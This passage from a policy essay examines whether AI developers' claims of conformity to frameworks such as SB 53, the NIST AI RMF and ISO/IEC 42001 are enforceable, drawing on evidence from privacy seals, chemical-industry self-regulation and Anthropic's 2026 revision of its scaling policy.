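If one of the six has hired nobody by 1 January, it will have broken its promise, but that is not a violation in itself. A court would be unlikely to treat the Accord as a contract, and a member of the public who sued over it would have to show that the companies meant to give outsiders enforceable rights. If a federal agency wrote the promise into a purchase contract, however, contract law and the False Claims Act could apply.

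Deception law is the more likely route, but it works better against false statements than broken promises. A promise implies that the company intends to keep it, so the FTC or a state would have to show that the company never meant to hire an auditor, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. The case is much simpler if the company's website says "outside auditors review our safety controls" and there are no auditors. Knowingly making the same false claim to federal officials could be a crime.

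The FTC's leaders may not want to bring a case that would discredit a White House agreement, so a state attorney general is the more likely plaintiff. California's attorney general could use SB 53, because its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside a developer's own framework. If a large frontier developer falsely claimed to have the auditors promised under the Accord, it could owe up to $1 million. If it had written that voluntary federal promise into its framework, state law would make the promise binding, and the developer could also owe a penalty for the missing audit.

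The Accord might also help companies under the Illinois act. If the federal standards due in January require independent audits and incident reports, Illinois could consider designating them as equivalent. A purely voluntary document would probably not qualify, since the act calls for one that "requires" audits.

### The reward for promising less

Critics object that a law punishing departures from a framework encourages developers to write weak ones. Suppose one developer promises three outside tests before each release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Each releases a model after a single test. The first has broken its framework and may owe $1 million, while the second has complied with its own, although they did the same thing. The first developer therefore has a reason to adopt the second's wording.

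SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover all ten subjects, and omitting one carries the same penalty as breaking the framework, so a developer cannot simply promise nothing. But the act only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it can answer that it decides case by case. New York's law protects better against vague commitments because it requires detail. The EU's code of practice avoids more of the problem because independent experts wrote it and a company cannot edit it before signing.

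Supporters can add that developers face other laws. A vague framework would not have protected OpenAI from the nuisance claim, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk applies whatever the framework contains. A developer must also publish and justify any material weakening of its framework, so critics can challenge the change.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Few companies would abandon a framework that customers and employees value to avoid a risk that small, but few would delay an important release to avoid it either.

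Some evidence suggests that developers are promising less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition alone could explain this, and a few changes over a short period are not enough to tell whether SB 53 contributed. OpenAI's appeal to ambiguous wording is more direct evidence that vagueness helps a developer once a law makes its framework binding.

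The objection that these laws encourage vague frameworks is strong enough to justify requiring minimum commitments, such as outside testing before a developer releases a model above a stated danger threshold. It does not justify letting developers ignore their promises, because that would remove the incentive for vagueness only by making clear frameworks worthless.

### Who checks

California has no inspector to check compliance with SB 53. Large developers write their own summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use and send them to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. According to a summary on LegiPlex, an earlier draft would have required annual independent audits, but the final act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

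The state therefore depends on tips, subpoenas and news. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Unlike the False Claims Act, it offers employees no share of any penalty. The investigation that led to Bonta's suit began only after the victim made the attack public, and Bonta says OpenAI then withheld most of what he asked for.

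From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and give it access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

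These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as TRUSTe's clients did. If the framework is weak, the auditor can only confirm that the developer followed it. A casual reader might mistake a clean audit for a finding that the model is safe, just as they might read too much into an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a narrow scope.

### Tarnbrook's statements in a developer's framework

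None of these laws covers Tarnbrook, because it sells software for one task and has not trained a general-purpose model with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. But suppose a large frontier developer whose model Tarnbrook uses had made the same three statements in its published framework, and the facts were the same.

The statement "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF" might be enough in California to describe how a developer incorporates national standards, though it seems short on detail for New York. The developer could hardly violate such a general statement.

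The statement "We follow the NIST AI RMF" would be a commitment that the developer must keep. With 32 subcategories unfinished, the attorney general could allege that the developer failed to comply with the framework and made a misleading statement about it, and could seek up to $2 million in California. The developer would cite the loose reading of "follow" in SolarWinds. It could also argue that the act penalises only failures related to catastrophic risk, and that an unfinished evaluation of hiring bias is unrelated. That argument would be much weaker if the unfinished items concerned security or the ability to shut a model down.

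If a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only its hosting unit, it would be misleading for the developer to offer the statement "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" as evidence that it trains its models safely. The good-faith exception would not help much, since the developer chose the certificate's scope and would struggle to argue that omitting it was reasonable. If Tarnbrook then copied the statement onto its own website, Section 5 would apply to Tarnbrook, but SB 53 would not.

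## Whether claims of conformity change conduct or reputation

California can now penalise a large frontier developer for departing from its own safety framework. An ordinary company that says it follows the AI RMF faces only the general law on false statements, which seldom reaches such claims. For most conformity claims, the practical question is whether they change how companies behave or only how people see those companies.

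A company is accountable for a claim if outsiders can check it and a false claim has consequences. Both conditions are necessary, so a heavy penalty for a claim that nobody can check is not enough, and neither is a published audit that nobody acts on.

In economics, a signal is an act requiring money or effort from which other people infer a quality they cannot see. Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s, using education as his example. Employers can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to finish. Similarly, a firm's signal is informative only if it takes more money or effort for bad firms to send than for good ones.

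Conformity claims often fail to distinguish companies that have done the work from those that have not. Tarnbrook can write "We follow the NIST AI RMF" as easily as a competitor that has completed all 72 subcategories. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs money, but a vendor that certifies only its hosting unit pays about the same whether or not it has tested its rankings.

Suppose 30% of hiring-software vendors are careful. If 60% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones claim to follow the framework, an employer who reads the claim should still put the chance that the vendor is careful at 30%. If only 20% of careless vendors make the claim, that chance rises to 56%. So the claim is useful to the employer only if something discourages careless vendors from making it.

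### When a false claim pays

Penalties could discourage false claims of conformity. Suppose a company earns an extra $2 million by falsely claiming to conform, and would pay $9.8 million if caught, the amount Illumina paid to settle with the Justice Department. On average, the company would still gain from the false claim if its chance of being caught were below about 20% ($2 million ÷ $9.8 million).

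The real chance of a penalty is probably much lower, since no agency appears to have charged anyone with falsely claiming to follow the AI RMF. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is $490,000 and the company still comes out $1.51 million ahead. At those odds, a penalty would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. A first FTC case deters even less because it carries no fine.

Enforcement gives a company a stronger reason to conform when conforming is cheap. The company earns the $2 million whether its claim is true or false, so it need only compare the cost of the work with the penalty it expects. At a 5% chance of being caught, any work that costs less than $490,000 is worth doing. A $40,000 bias test is worth doing even at a 0.5% chance. Modest enforcement might therefore get companies to do only the cheap parts of a framework.

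Liability can also make a claim of conformity informative even when the claim is easy to make, because only a company that is lying expects to be held liable for it later. This works only for claims that somebody could prove false, so saying that a company's practices are "informed by" a framework will never be much of a signal.

### Seals on websites

Testing whether certified companies behave better requires a measure of behaviour that does not come from the certifier. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compares popular websites that had a privacy seal with those that did not, using ratings of about half a million sites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned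 for spyware.

| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Rate | Rate among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were slightly less trustworthy than sites without it. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He attributed it to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide had the most to gain from a seal and could easily get one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. The FTC later accused TRUSTe of skipping its annual reviews.

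TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings when an earlier version of the study circulated. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before getting the seal. Both statements could be true even if the seal didn't help visitors much, because a certifier can improve each applicant a little and still attract worse applicants than average.

A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, much as employers will assume that Tarnbrook's certificate covers its rankings.

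BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and seems to have done better, though three bad sites are too few for much confidence. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Certifiers paid by the companies they certify have an obvious reason not to check as closely.

### Polluters with and without an auditor

Chemical companies ran a voluntary programme that looks much like the AI RMF. Public opinion of the American industry sank after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and had its chief executive sign the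 result. The association had not expelled any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants had to report under federal law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

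The gap in that last finding was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a model that allows for fixed differences between companies, and they warn against concluding that the programme made things worse. They can say only that it did not visibly help. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised both its membership and its falling pollution.

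They also describe how such a code could work as a "smoke screen". If every company adopts it, outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, and a member that causes an accident can cite the code as evidence that it was not negligent. A defendant that cites the AI RMF as evidence of reasonable care would be making the same argument.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has a better record. It shares its basic design with ISO/IEC 42001 and also leaves companies to set their own goals, but certified companies must let outside auditors in. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American plants subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Certified plants were in breach of those rules 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, and the others 12.5%. After adjusting for the kinds of plant that seek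 certification, Potoski and Prakash estimated that it reduced time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

Most of that benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which rests on the debatable assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it gets certified. The authors suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care did not. The managers and regulators they interviewed thought so too, but the authors did not test the idea.

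Later findings on ISO 14001 vary. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) lists several studies that found no link between certification and environmental performance. Potoski and Prakash (2014) argue in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the results differ because the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

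Some companies hold a certificate but ignore the management system it covers. For a 2006 article, *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese firms with ISO 9000 quality certificates. They found that firms followed the standard more faithfully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. All of these firms had passed an audit, so passing one evidently did not ensure that a firm followed the standard faithfully. An employer may therefore do more good by asking Tarnbrook for its bias results every year than by filing a copy of its certificate.

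### Promises by AI companies

The closest study of AI companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

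"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed conduct met the commitments they had signed. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so a company could sign them and do nothing until someone noticed.

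These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose it would have scored zero, though the signatories had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores cannot show what the commitments achieved, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. The paper recommends that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 could do that by March 2027.

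No study yet seems to have compared the conduct of companies that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF with that of similar companies that do not, so claims that these frameworks do or do not make AI safer currently rest on analogy. The certificates are recent, but the greater obstacle is the lack of data comparable to the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. A researcher would need to know, for instance, how often each vendor's software passed men and women to interview. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use some automated hiring tools to publish such figures, which could be a start.

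### Judges and the paperwork

Claims of conformity can hide poor conduct more effectively if courts accept them. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without saying which procedures would satisfy it, employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue in *When Organizations Rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and later in the courts.

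Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, then asked whether judges' deference to employers' organisational structures affected who won. They drew a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of structure. An opinion counted as deferring to a structure if the judge took it as evidence against discrimination without considering whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. The average opinion deferred to 0.40 structures and scrutinised 0.42. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, even with controls for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the stage of the case.

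In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman complained that her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

The statistics do not prove that deference caused the employers' victories, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might mention its grievance procedure to round out the opinion. The effect on employees still matters, because many of the structures did not do what judges assumed. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that diversity training and networking programmes did little for the careers of women and minorities, while hiring and promotion goals enforced by a federal agency did help.

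Judges could plausibly defer to AI governance measures in the same way. The AI RMF is as vague as the Civil Rights Act, and few judges can assess a ranking model for themselves. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate signed by a professional auditor would also look more impressive than a staff handbook. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to infer an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly, and liability under the Texas AI act depends on intent.

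The main reason for doubt is that software is easier to examine than a manager. Lawyers can run the same CV through it twice, with a man's name and then a woman's. In a disparate-impact case the court also has the pass rates, so it has less need to guess. Workday's certificate and attestation have apparently not swayed any ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, but one case is weak evidence, and deference to employers' procedures took decades to develop. In 1998 the Supreme Court made anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures part of an employer's legal defence. Legislators can give a framework legal weight much faster by writing it into a statute, as Colorado's did in 2024.

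### What buyers and insurers ask for

Companies keep paying for certificates, so they presumably benefit from them. Benjamin Edelman cites research finding that merchants with a seal on price-comparison websites could charge more without losing customers. Large buyers can also require their suppliers to be certified, as Ford has with ISO 14001.

A demand like Ford's makes a certificate valuable even if it shows nothing about the supplier. If the buyer checks only that a certificate exists, the supplier will buy the cheapest one that qualifies. A buyer that reads the scope, asks for the statement of applicability and can cancel the contract is a more effective check than most regulators, because it knows the product and the supplier already listens to it.

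Insurers have an even stronger reason to check, since they pay when things go wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said this was untrue for most of the company's systems, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An AI vendor that made a false conformity claim on an insurance form could likewise lose its cover when it needed it.

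The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, publishes its own standard for AI agents, has companies audited against it and arranges insurance for them. A certifier with a financial stake in the outcome has a reason to be strict that TRUSTe did not have. That reason extends only to the losses it insures, however, and most applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects never make a claim.

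### Anthropic's pause commitment

Concern for their reputation is supposed to restrain companies when the law does not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has provided a test of this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

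Anthropic (2026) publicly gave three reasons. The capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, because its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge while longer studies remained inconclusive. It also said that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable intelligence services. Anthropic added that it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

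The argument about impossible safeguards is weak because a commitment to pause only matters when a company cannot build them. Anthropic's better argument is that a pause by one careful company might only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But that risk was equally foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic expected governments to step in before it mattered.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, a strategy it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July. Frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to say what the company has promised, though it is reasonable when the technology changes this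 fast.

After the change, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

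"Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The charge about branding is harder to dismiss, because people who joined or praised the company because of the old commitment cannot take that back. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people have signed, among them Nobel and Turing laureates. The signatories include safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably do not all object to the same thing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

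The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what it would have raised without the controversy, but investors did not desert the company. They had little reason to, because a promise to stop work is mostly a cost to shareholders. A damaged reputation constrains a company only when the people it has disappointed have something the company needs. Disappointed safety researchers can refuse to work there, criticise it and press for legislation, which may matter in the long run, but they could not stop the sale.

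The episode also shows how companies can adapt once a law like SB 53 applies to their promises. Anthropic says it addresses the new legal requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its ambitious goals are in a different document from the one written with regulators in mind. That is sensible legal drafting, but SB 53 can still apply to the company's other statements.

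### A record to enforce or a substitute for rules

People who welcome conformity claims argue that each one leaves a record that can be used against the company, as Illumina's statements about standards were in the case against it. Voluntary frameworks can also become a basis for law. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

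Others argue that such claims take the place of rules, and their best example is TRUSTe, a privacy seal program. Benjamin Edelman says its founders were reputable companies that preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. That same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped found TRUSTe, told the agency it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. A decade later Edelman found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than average.

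The argument about records holds only for claims that are specific enough to prove false and that come to the attention of someone with the power to sue. The opposing argument is strongest while legislators are still deciding whether to act, because companies' voluntary frameworks then look like a reason to wait. By the time anyone learns that companies did not follow them, the chance to legislate may have passed.

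American nuclear power suggests that voluntary and binding rules can work together. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with reducing the risk of accidents. Its members knew that the federal regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Potoski and Prakash likewise do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if environmental law were weaker.

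Responsible Care improved too, once outsiders could show that it was failing. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had by then replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. They could do that research only because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme. If hiring-software vendors had to publish pass rates by sex, race and age, an employer could compare Tarnbrook with its competitors without knowing which framework any of them followed.
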